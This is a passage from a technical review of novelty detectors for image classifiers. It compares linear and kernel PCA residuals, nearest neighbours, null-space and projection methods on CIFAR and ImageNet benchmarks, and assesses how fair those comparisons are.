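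The Swiss roll that Fang and colleagues mention as an example of straight-line distance failing comes from this work. Points on neighbouring turns of the roll can be close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, as *Diffusion Processes on Implicit Manifolds* (2026) also points out. A novel vector in the gap between two turns can therefore be close to the training data without lying on the sheet.

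This can make a nearest-neighbour detector rank vectors in the wrong order. Suppose that the training vectors on one turn form a square grid with spacing 1, and that the next turn is 1 away. A familiar vector that is not in the training set, in the middle of a grid square, is 0.71 from the nearest training vector. A novel vector in the gap, directly above a training vector and halfway to the next turn, is 0.5 away, so the detector ranks it as more familiar. Distance from the local plane gives the right order, since it is 0 for the familiar vector and 0.5 for the novel one.

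The problem gets worse when the sheet has more dimensions. With ten dimensions and the same spacing, a familiar vector in the middle of a grid cell is 1.58 from its nearest neighbour, while its distance from the local plane is still 0. Xuhui Li and colleagues say they use the structure of the data because of this kind of unreliability in high dimensions.

The detector also has to choose the right plane for each input. Every point outside a circle lies on two of the circle's tangent lines, so the smallest distance to any tangent would be 0 for all of these points, however far away they are. Using the tangent at the nearest training vector avoids this. A sheet with an edge is still a problem, because inputs just beyond the edge lie on the same plane as familiar ones.

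Xuhui Li and colleagues describe their results as competitive with other detectors on common and large-scale benchmarks. Fang and colleagues compare the method with others on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet18 trained with a contrastive loss. The tangent distance has an average FPR95 of 9.87%, compared with 11.07% for nearest neighbours and 7.35% for the cosine-Gaussian residual with random features. The local planes therefore seem to help a little, but less than the kernel. All three AUROCs are between 97.9% and 98.4%, so the methods are hard to tell apart on this benchmark.

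### The kernel null space

Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues (2013), in *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection*, used class labels to remove the variation within each known class. They look for directions v in the kernel's feature space that satisfy two conditions:

- all training vectors of the same class have the same projection onto v
- the class means do not all have the same projection onto v

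With C linearly independent classes there are C − 1 such directions, and projecting onto all of them maps each class to a single point. The novelty score is the distance from a new input's projection to the nearest class point. The method finds the directions by running kernel PCA with all components and then solving a second eigenvalue problem within the span of the training images. Exact solutions exist when the training images are linearly independent, as the images of distinct vectors always are under a Gaussian kernel.

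The kernel residual does not count variation along the leading components, whether that variation is between classes or within them. The null-space score leaves out variation within classes but counts variation between them. It also leaves out everything outside the span of the training images, which the kernel residual counts.

Suppose that (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the four-point circle form one class and the opposite two points form another. With γ = 0.5, the single null direction can be scaled to map the classes to 1 and −1. The unseen vector (0.71, 0.71) maps to 1.31, so its score is 0.31. The centre and a very distant vector both map to 0 and score 1. But (0.35, 0.35), halfway to the centre, maps to 0.89 and scores only 0.11. With few classes there are few null directions, so a novel input can easily map close to a class point by chance.

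Bodesheim and colleagues tested the method on two image collections, Caltech-256 and ImageNet, with either five or ten known classes. Their inputs were histograms of local image patterns, since the work predates the use of deep network features for this task. These are median AUROCs over many random choices of known classes, with an exponential kernel designed for histograms:

| Dataset and known classes | Null space | Support vector machine | Gaussian process, one per class | Gaussian process, all classes together |
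|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, 5 | 72.53% | 63.88% | 65.58% | 61.97% |
| Caltech-256, 10 | 70.18% | 65.37% | 64.07% | 61.59% |
| ImageNet, 5 | 68.14% | 61.96% | 60.63% | 57.74% |
| ImageNet, 10 | 65.98% | 60.41% | 57.81% | 55.29% |

The null space is about 5 to 7 points better than the best alternative in every row. When all the methods use a simpler kernel, the advantage on ImageNet with ten classes falls to 2.6 points.

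The Gaussian process columns are also a test of a kernel residual, although Bodesheim and colleagues do not describe them that way. The score is the process's predictive variance,

k(z, z) − k_zᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_z

which is the uncentred residual of Friguet and Chapel with a constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. The null space therefore beats this version of the residual by 6 to 11 points. When there was only one known class, all the methods performed about equally, so the improvement seems to come from modelling several labelled classes jointly.

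The method is hard to apply to all of ImageNet-1K. The exact version requires the full kernel matrix, and the usual approximations remove the null space. When more than a million images are mapped into 4,096 dimensions, they normally vary within classes along every direction, so no direction can map each class to a single point. A detector could instead use the directions with the least within-class variation, but it would need a rule for how many to keep.

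### Projections instead of a residual

Two detectors from 2025 run kernel PCA and score the projections onto the kept components instead of the residual. Both are for finding outliers in a dataset that already contains some. Outliers in such a dataset can dominate a leading component and so have small residuals.

Kernel Outlier Detection, the method of Dağıdır and colleagues, relies on the idea that an outlier in many dimensions should also be an outlier along some line. For a direction v and a vector f of projections, it computes

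|v·f − median| / MAD

where the median and the MAD (median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect) come from the projections of the whole dataset onto v. The score takes the largest value over thousands of directions. They include the principal components, lines from a robust centre through single data points, lines through pairs of points, and random directions. Before combining these four types, the method divides each type's scores by their median so that no type dominates.

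On artificial data with regular points around a circle and a cluster of outliers near its centre, this method ranked every outlier above every regular point, even when outliers made up 20% of the data. The one-class support vector machine put none of the outliers among its top scores. On real images the results were mixed. With 5% outliers in Fashion-MNIST, the method's precision was 80% of that of the best detector, the one-class support vector machine.

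*Localized Kernel Projection Outlyingness* (Tamamori, 2025) adds a clustering step because a single overall centre can make a small but normal cluster look anomalous. The method groups the kernel PCA projections into clusters, then searches for the direction in which the input is most extreme relative to its own cluster. It also divides the score by the cluster's size, so inputs in small clusters look more anomalous.

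Tamamori compared the method with Hoffmann's kernel residual on ten standard datasets and reported an average AUROC of 84.3% for the new method and 81.0% for the residual, although the ten published values for the residual average 79.7%. Each method scored higher on five datasets. Most of the difference in the averages comes from Optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, where the new method scored 92.2% and the residual 58.5%. An earlier projection method without clustering scored 92.6% on the same digits, so clustering probably doesn't explain the new method's higher score there. None of the differences between pairs of methods was statistically significant. Tamamori chose every method's settings using labelled outliers, which designers of novelty detectors usually lack.

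Clustering can treat a tight group of outliers as a normal cluster, as it did with a group at the centre of a ring.

Projections are riskier when the training data are clean. In the four-point example, the centre and a very distant vector both project to the mean of the training images. With two components, this mean is also the median along every direction, so both would look more familiar than the training vectors under a projection score. The residual detects them because it includes the part of their images that the projections miss.

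### One subspace, many, or a learned map

A single subspace uses the training data efficiently, since every image helps to determine every direction. However, it can also include the space between classes, where there may be no familiar data. A kernel reduces this problem, but its width has to suit all classes at once. Another option is to fit a single curved surface directly. *Quadric Hypersurface Intersection for Manifold Learning in Feature Space* (2021) describes the data by a set of quadratic equations and averages an input's approximate distances from the surfaces they define. A quadratic equation can describe some curved shapes exactly, such as the circle a² + b² = 1, but a general quadratic equation in 2,048 features has about 2.1 million coefficients.

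Separate models can adapt to each part of the data. In the experiments of Bodesheim and colleagues, fitting one Gaussian process per class improved AUROC by 2.5 to 3.6 points over fitting one to all classes together. But each model has less training data. A plane with 20 dimensions needs at least 21 training vectors, and a larger set includes more distant vectors, where the sheet may have curved away from the plane. Storage also grows with the number of models. For ImageNet-1K with a ResNet50, storing 20 directions for every training vector would take 210 gigabytes in single precision. Storing 20 per class would take only 164 megabytes, but each plane would then have to fit about 1,300 images.

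A learned map doesn't require choosing a kernel by hand and can score an input without comparing it with the training set. But training controls the map's reconstructions only where there are training data, as the dSprites result shows.

For features from image classifiers, the available comparisons favour fitting a single subspace after a fixed kernel map. The cosine-Gaussian residual with random features beat the tangent distance by 2.5 points of FPR95 on CIFAR-10 and the autoencoder by 11.6 points on ImageNet-1K. However, both comparisons come from Fang and colleagues, who developed the kernel detector and do not report how they tuned the autoencoder. An autoencoder with a much shorter code, trained on unit-length features, would be a stronger competitor.

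## Whether nonlinear residuals beat linear ones

Ordinary PCA on unscaled features is a weak baseline for kernel PCA, because most of the kernel's lead over it on ImageNet-1K comes from scaling the feature vectors to length one (see "Scaling features to equal length: the cosine kernel"). Comparing the cosine residual with the cosine-Gaussian residual is a better test of whether a curved fit helps, because both use scaled features but the cosine residual fits a flat subspace. Guan and colleagues proposed another reasonable baseline, the linear residual divided by the length of the feature vector.

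### CIFAR-10 and contrastive training

In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested both of their residuals on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. These are averages over the five novel test sets:

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp of the logits | 38.02% | 93.05% |
| Cosine residual | 37.78% | 91.20% |
| Nearest neighbours | 30.77% | 94.15% |
| Cosine-Gaussian residual, random features | 27.34% | 94.95% |

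On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian kernel lowers the cosine residual's FPR95 by 10.4 points and raises its AUROC by 3.8. On ImageNet-1K, the changes are 9.8 and 3.7 points. The two datasets differ greatly in size and number of classes, so these similar gains are the best evidence from the developers' own tests that a flat subspace misses something. Without the Gaussian kernel, the cosine residual ties with the log-sum-exp on CIFAR-10 FPR95 and does worse on AUROC, although the log-sum-exp needs no subspace.

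Changing how the network is trained has a larger effect than changing the detector. Supervised contrastive training pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Fang and colleagues compared the kernel residual with nearest neighbours on networks of both kinds:

| Network | FPR95, neighbours | FPR95, kernel | AUROC, neighbours | AUROC, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
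| CIFAR-10, standard | 30.77% | 27.34% | 94.15% | 94.95% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 11.07% | 7.35% | 97.93% | 98.37% |
| ImageNet-1K, standard | 53.97% | 48.60% | 85.01% | 87.53% |
| ImageNet-1K, contrastive | 38.47% | 32.11% | 90.91% | 92.86% |

Contrastive training lowers the nearest-neighbour FPR95 by 15 to 20 points, while the kernel lowers it by only 3 to 6. With contrastive training, the kernel's lead in AUROC shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and from 2.5 to 2.0 on ImageNet-1K, but its lead in FPR95 grows slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4 to 6.4 on ImageNet-1K.

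Nearest-neighbour distance is itself a nonlinear score, so outperforming it doesn't show that nonlinear residuals are better than linear ones. The 2025 tables for contrastive networks omit both the linear and cosine residuals, so they can't show whether a nonlinear fit helps less when classes are better separated.

The kernel detector also compares best with other detectors on the contrastive ResNet50. With low-confidence landmarks, it averages 20.09% FPR95 and 94.94% AUROC. The closest detector by FPR95 is NNGuide, which multiplies the log-sum-exp by a measure of similarity to training images. It averages 26.86% FPR95 and 92.69% AUROC.

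### Residuals combined with ReAct

Designers often combine a residual with the classifier's outputs. ReAct is a method that caps every feature at a fixed ceiling before the final layer computes the logits, because a few very large activations can make the network overconfident on novel images. Following Guan and colleagues, Fang and colleagues combined ReAct's score with a residual, so that an input far from the subspace looks less familiar. The FPR95 results for a standard ResNet50 are:

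| Combined with ReAct | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 20.38% | 24.20% | 33.85% | 47.30% | 31.43% |
| Linear residual divided by length | 10.17% | 18.50% | 27.31% | 18.67% | 18.66% |
| Cosine-Gaussian, random features | 10.77% | 18.70% | 28.69% | 12.57% | 17.68% |
| Cosine-Gaussian, low-confidence landmarks | 8.83% | 12.20% | 22.98% | 17.02% | 15.26% |

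The average AUROCs are 92.95%, 95.76%, 95.98% and 96.79%. In the 2024 paper, the cosine residual with ReAct has an average FPR95 of 19.73% and an AUROC of 95.49%, slightly worse than the linear version.

The large differences between standalone residuals almost disappear when the residuals are added to ReAct. Adding the linear residual lowers ReAct's FPR95 by 12.8 points, and adding the random-feature kernel residual lowers it by 13.7. The kernel's lead of about one point comes entirely from Textures, since the linear version is better by 0.2 to 1.4 points on the other three test sets.

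The two residuals may contain different information despite the near-tie. ReAct already separates most of the plants and scenes, which leaves less room for any residual to improve on it. ReAct is weakest on Textures, where both residuals help a great deal. The comparison also uses the length-divided linear residual, which avoids much of the problem with the undivided version that failed on its own. Still, someone who plans to use a combined score on a network like this one has little reason to add random Fourier features.

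Low-confidence landmarks provide stronger evidence for nonlinear residuals. They still beat the linear version by 3.4 points on the ResNet50, and by much more on a MobileNetV2. On the MobileNetV2, the average FPR95 is 48.91% for ReAct alone, 36.75% with the linear residual, 34.66% with random features and 26.42% with low-confidence landmarks. Part of that ten-point lead over the linear residual comes from SUN and Places, where it is hard to interpret because many Places images contain ImageNet objects. But FPR95 also falls from 35.84% to 23.69% on iNaturalist, the cleanest of the four sets.

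Low-confidence landmarks still beat random features when the score includes the log-sum-exp, even though these landmarks are the training images with the lowest log-sum-exp. Their advantage does shrink on the ResNet50, where it is 10.5 points without ReAct and 2.4 with it. On the MobileNetV2 it is 8.2 points, which suggests that the landmarks add information that a test image's own logits do not contain.

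Other methods reach similar results without a subspace or a kernel. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, has an average FPR95 of 20.05% on the ResNet50, within 2.4 points of the random-feature kernel with ReAct.

### A vision transformer

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Fang and colleagues used a version trained first on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and then on ImageNet-1K. The kernel residuals do much less well here:

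| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 49.84% | 87.11% |
| Log-sum-exp of the logits | 40.97% | 87.94% |
| ViM | 38.83% | 89.85% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 40.28% | 91.28% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.75% | 86.65% |
| Cosine-Gaussian, random features | 51.25% | 87.34% |
| Cosine-Gaussian, low-confidence landmarks | 41.92% | 88.92% |
| The two kernel residuals combined | 32.20% | 88.59% |

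The random-feature residual accepts more novel images than the largest softmax probability, the simplest score in the table. With low-confidence landmarks, the kernel residual performs about as well as the log-sum-exp, but Mahalanobis++, the Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one, is better by both measures. The kernel residuals beat nearest neighbours, as Fang and colleagues emphasise, but nearest neighbours has the highest FPR95 in the table.

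This comparison includes no linear or cosine residual on its own. The closest method is ViM, which subtracts a multiple of the unscaled linear residual from the log-sum-exp. Compared with the log-sum-exp alone, ViM lowers FPR95 by 2.1 points and raises AUROC by 1.9 on ViT-B/16, but it raises FPR95 from 58.41% to 61.81% on the standard ResNet50. The ordinary linear residual can therefore help on some networks. It may work better on the transformer because feature length distorts it less there, though the results don't test this.

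Combining the two kernel residuals gives the lowest FPR95 in the table, which Fang and colleagues count as a new best result. The improvement of almost ten points is further evidence that the two approximations produce different residuals. But the combination's AUROC is slightly lower than that of low-confidence landmarks alone, mostly because of Textures, where it is 78.08%, compared with 89.15% and 87.04% for the two parts. Mahalanobis++ and ViM both have higher AUROCs than the combination.

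### Features from earlier layers

A ResNet50 consists mainly of four successive blocks, and the detectors normally use features from after the last one. Later layers rearrange the features until a single linear layer can tell the classes apart, so one might expect more curvature earlier in the network and more benefit from a kernel. Fang and colleagues applied the kernel residual after each block and averaged the results over the four ImageNet-1K test sets:

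| Features from | FPR95, random features | AUROC, random features | FPR95, landmarks | AUROC, landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 80.87% | 67.42% | 80.48% | 67.86% |
| Block 2 | 79.69% | 67.52% | 79.96% | 68.26% |
| Block 3 | 72.38% | 74.72% | 61.59% | 80.53% |
| Block 4 | 48.60% | 87.53% | 38.15% | 91.02% |

Even after block 3, both kernel residuals have a higher FPR95 than the 58.40% of the cosine residual on the final features. The choice of features therefore matters more than whether the fit is linear or nonlinear. Fang and colleagues attribute the trend to early layers responding to fine-grained patterns and later ones to meaning.

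They did not compute a linear or cosine residual on the earlier blocks, so the kernel could still have a larger advantage there. The comparison between blocks also depends on how they set the kernel width. Typical angles between feature vectors differ from layer to layer, so a γ that suits the last block may be far too small or too large for the first.

### An independent comparison of 22 scores

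*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* independently tests the kernel detector. It compares 22 scores on two kinds of network: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch with three methods, and a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned. It uses four familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet) and several training runs for each setting.

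Three of the scores are residuals from a single subspace:

- the linear residual divided by the length of the feature vector
- an undivided linear residual, measured from an origin at which the logits have no constant term
- the cosine-Gaussian residual with low-confidence landmarks

The study chose all settings using familiar data only, keeping the values that best identified the classifier's mistakes on familiar validation images. For the kernel residual, these settings were the kernel width, the number of landmarks (between 2,000 and 5,000) and the explained variance (between 85% and 99%). This removes the main doubt about the developers' results, discussed in "How kernel width and the number of components change what counts as novel". It may also put the kernel at some disadvantage, because the best settings for finding mistakes are not necessarily good for finding novel images.

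The main measure is AUGRC, which reflects how often a system would accept an input and be wrong about it, averaged over thresholds. For each familiar dataset, the authors ranked the scores and identified a top group, whose members do not differ significantly from one another in average rank. They also divided the novel test sets into near, middle and far, using distances between images in CLIP, a separate network trained on pictures and captions. On the vision transformer, the top groups look like this:

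| Distance | Novel images for the CIFAR datasets | Scores in the top groups |
|---|---|---|
| Near | another CIFAR dataset, TinyImageNet | length-divided linear residual, ViM, Mahalanobis++ and three others, depending on the dataset |
| Middle | iSUN, LSUN, SVHN | cosine-Gaussian residual, for three of the four familiar datasets |
| Far | Places365, Textures | undivided linear residual, ViM and pNML |

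(pNML combines the predicted probabilities with the linear geometry of the training features.)

The kernel residual clearly does better in the middle group, while linear residuals do well in the nearer and farther groups. Distance alone does not easily explain this pattern. For TinyImageNet, the grouping changes, with Places365 and Textures in the middle group and SVHN in the far group. The content of the images probably matters at least as much as their distance from the training data.

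The middle-group result also depends on how the test sets are grouped. A common two-way division into near and far puts SVHN in the far group with Places365 and Textures. With this division, the top group of scores on far images for CIFAR-10 contained the length-divided linear residual and pNML but not the kernel residual. For CIFAR-100, it contained eight scores, including both the kernel residual and the undivided linear one. This comparison leaves out iSUN and LSUN, on which the kernel residual does well, and their removal may explain part of the change.

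The study makes many pairwise comparisons without correcting for their number. After a correction, the kernel residual remains in the three middle groups, but the average top group on the transformer grows from 2.5 to 4.3 scores. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the kernel residual is among the best scores in these settings than that linear residuals are worse.

On VGG-13, residuals of any kind seldom reach the top groups, though the undivided linear residual reaches some for far images with one of the three training methods. Logit scores do best on near images. On middle and far images, the best scores mostly measure the angle between a feature vector and the classifier's weights or the distance to the boundaries between classes.

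The authors relate this difference to neural collapse, in which a well-trained classifier gathers the features of each class around one point and aligns its weights with those points. One of their measures of alignment is 0 when the weights match the class means up to scale and 2 when the two are unrelated. Averaged over training runs, it is between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13 and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the transformer. If each class is nearly a point and the classifier's weights show where the points are, distance to a point is a natural score and a subspace adds little. The transformer's classes are more spread out, so a subspace has more structure to describe. But the two networks also differ in architecture and previous training, and the authors say the association may not be causal.

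Ideally, a designer could choose between a linear and a kernel residual by measuring collapse, without needing any novel images. One predictor uses eight such measurements to recommend scores. It worked well when fitted to VGG-13 and applied to a ResNet-18. On fine-tuned transformers, where the residuals are competitive, its recommendations were about as good as a random list of the same length.

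Another result suggests a linear alternative to the kernel, which is to fit a separate subspace to each class and compute the length-divided residual from the subspace of the predicted class. This beat the version with one shared subspace in all 32 paired comparisons on VGG-13 and in 26 of 32 on the transformer. Several flat subspaces can follow the overall arrangement of classes without a kernel width to choose. The per-class version joined two more top groups on each kind of network, but it was still not the best score in most settings.

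All four familiar datasets are small. In a further test on 47 networks trained on ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ came first most often, in 34% of cases. This fits its good result on ViT-B/16.

### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studies a related task, predicting which of a classifier's answers are wrong. The images show known classes but may be corrupted, drawn in an unusual style or naturally difficult, so a perfect novelty detector would not necessarily do well.

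Their method, CANARY, uses a linear subspace in an unusual way:

1. Run PCA on the features of correctly classified training images and keep 512 components.
2. For a new image, take the part of its feature vector outside the subspace. This is a vector, and the linear residual is its length.
3. Measure the distance from this vector to its 100th nearest neighbour among the corresponding vectors of training images in the predicted class.
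4. Convert that distance and the largest softmax probability to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images, and combine the two with a weight chosen on clean validation data.

Shin and Kim then replaced the linear subspace with one from cosine-kernel PCA. This changed the combined score's AUROC by at most 0.07 percentage points on four networks. Results from autoencoders were within 0.2 points of those from PCA. Their explanation is that nearest-neighbour distance depends on the local arrangement of the training vectors, which hardly changes with the method used to produce the vectors.

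This is good evidence that scaling the features adds little to this particular method, but it says less about curved fits. The cosine kernel still uses a flat subspace, and Shin and Kim did not make the same swap with a Gaussian kernel. The subspace also has limited influence on the final score, since the weight on the softmax probability is between 0.70 and 0.95. The average AUROCs over 77 kinds of altered or difficult images show how small the whole contribution can be:

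| Network | Softmax probability alone | SIRC, with residual length | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 84.71% | 85.45% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 85.33% | 85.76% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 83.17% | 84.06% |

On ViT-B/16, CANARY improves on the softmax probability by only 0.08 points, so almost any subspace would come close to a tie. The tie is more informative on the other two networks, where CANARY improves on the softmax probability by 0.45 and 0.88 points.

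The earlier method SIRC combines the softmax probability with the length of a linear residual. CANARY beats it by 0.4 to 0.9 points, several times the largest effect of changing the subspace. The two methods also combine their parts with different formulas, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that how a detector scores the part outside the subspace can matter more than whether it scaled the features before fitting.

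Feature-based detectors do much worse at this task when used alone. On ViT-B/16, ViM averages 70.69% AUROC and nearest-neighbour distance averages 49.39%, about the same as guessing. Shin and Kim include kernel PCA among the methods that predict mistakes less well than the softmax probability does.

They attribute this to overlap with the classifier. Measuring distance within the predicted class instead of over all training images raises AUROC by 5.6 points when they use the residual alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combine it with the softmax probability. The ReAct results show a similar pattern, with large differences between residuals used alone and small differences after combination. In both cases, the classifier's outputs seem to contain much of the information that makes one residual better than another.

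### How fair the comparisons are

None of these experiments changes only the curvature of the fit and also meets the other conditions for a fair test:

| Comparison | Length handled alike on both sides | Settings chosen without novel images | Repeated on several networks or runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and cosine-Gaussian residuals, alone | yes | not stated | one network per dataset |
| Linear and cosine-Gaussian residuals with ReAct | similar, but not the same | not stated | two networks, one run each |
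| Linear and kernel residuals among 22 scores | only partly | yes | yes |
| Linear and cosine subspaces in CANARY | no, scaling is the change | yes | four networks |

Comparing cosine with cosine-Gaussian residuals comes closest to isolating the effect of curvature, and the cosine-Gaussian residuals have an FPR95 about ten points lower on both datasets. The size of this gain is uncertain because the kernel width may have been tuned on the novel test sets. But Fang and colleagues also got good results with kernels learned from class labels, which suggests that tuning does not account for all of the gain.

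The independent study solves the tuning problem, but its kernel residual, unlike the linear ones, scales the features, applies a Gaussian kernel and uses landmarks selected by the classifier's confidence. A lead could therefore come from the choice of landmarks rather than from curvature, as on ImageNet-1K in "Whether a closer approximation detects better". Adding the plain cosine residual and a version with uniform landmarks to the 22 scores would separate these effects.

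The developers' tests also leave out the hardest kind of novelty, unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. Their novel images are plants, scenes, textures and house numbers. They did not test CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other objects, or ImageNet networks on the cleaner NINCO set. In the independent study, the kernel residual is missing from the transformer's top groups on such near images. A user who mainly expects this kind of novelty therefore has little evidence for preferring the kernel.

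One of the competitors' figures in the 2025 paper is also almost certainly wrong. On the ResNet50, the paper lists a gradient-based method called LowDim, combined with ReAct, as accepting 0.00% of Places but 45.34% of SUN, which contains similar scenes. On the MobileNetV2, the same method accepts 57.05% of Places. The zero makes the method's average look much better than it should. This puts the kernel detector at a disadvantage, so it doesn't suggest bias, but it is a reason to check individual entries before relying on a close ranking.

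Random variation matters most for the close results. Fang and colleagues do not report how much their results vary over repeated draws of the random Fourier features. With ReAct on the ResNet50, the random-feature kernel beats the linear residual by one point. The limited number of test images alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.2 points. Redrawing the features or retraining the network would add an unknown amount of variation. Low-confidence landmarks involve no random draw, but the selection depends on the particular trained network.

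Measuring the first of these would take little computation. Once the training features are stored, refitting the detector with new random features would probably take no more than a few minutes on the graphics processor that Fang and colleagues used. Ten draws for each of several ResNet50s, with the cosine residual fitted to the same features, would show whether the kernel's ten-point lead is stable. The same runs could include NINCO with very little extra computation.
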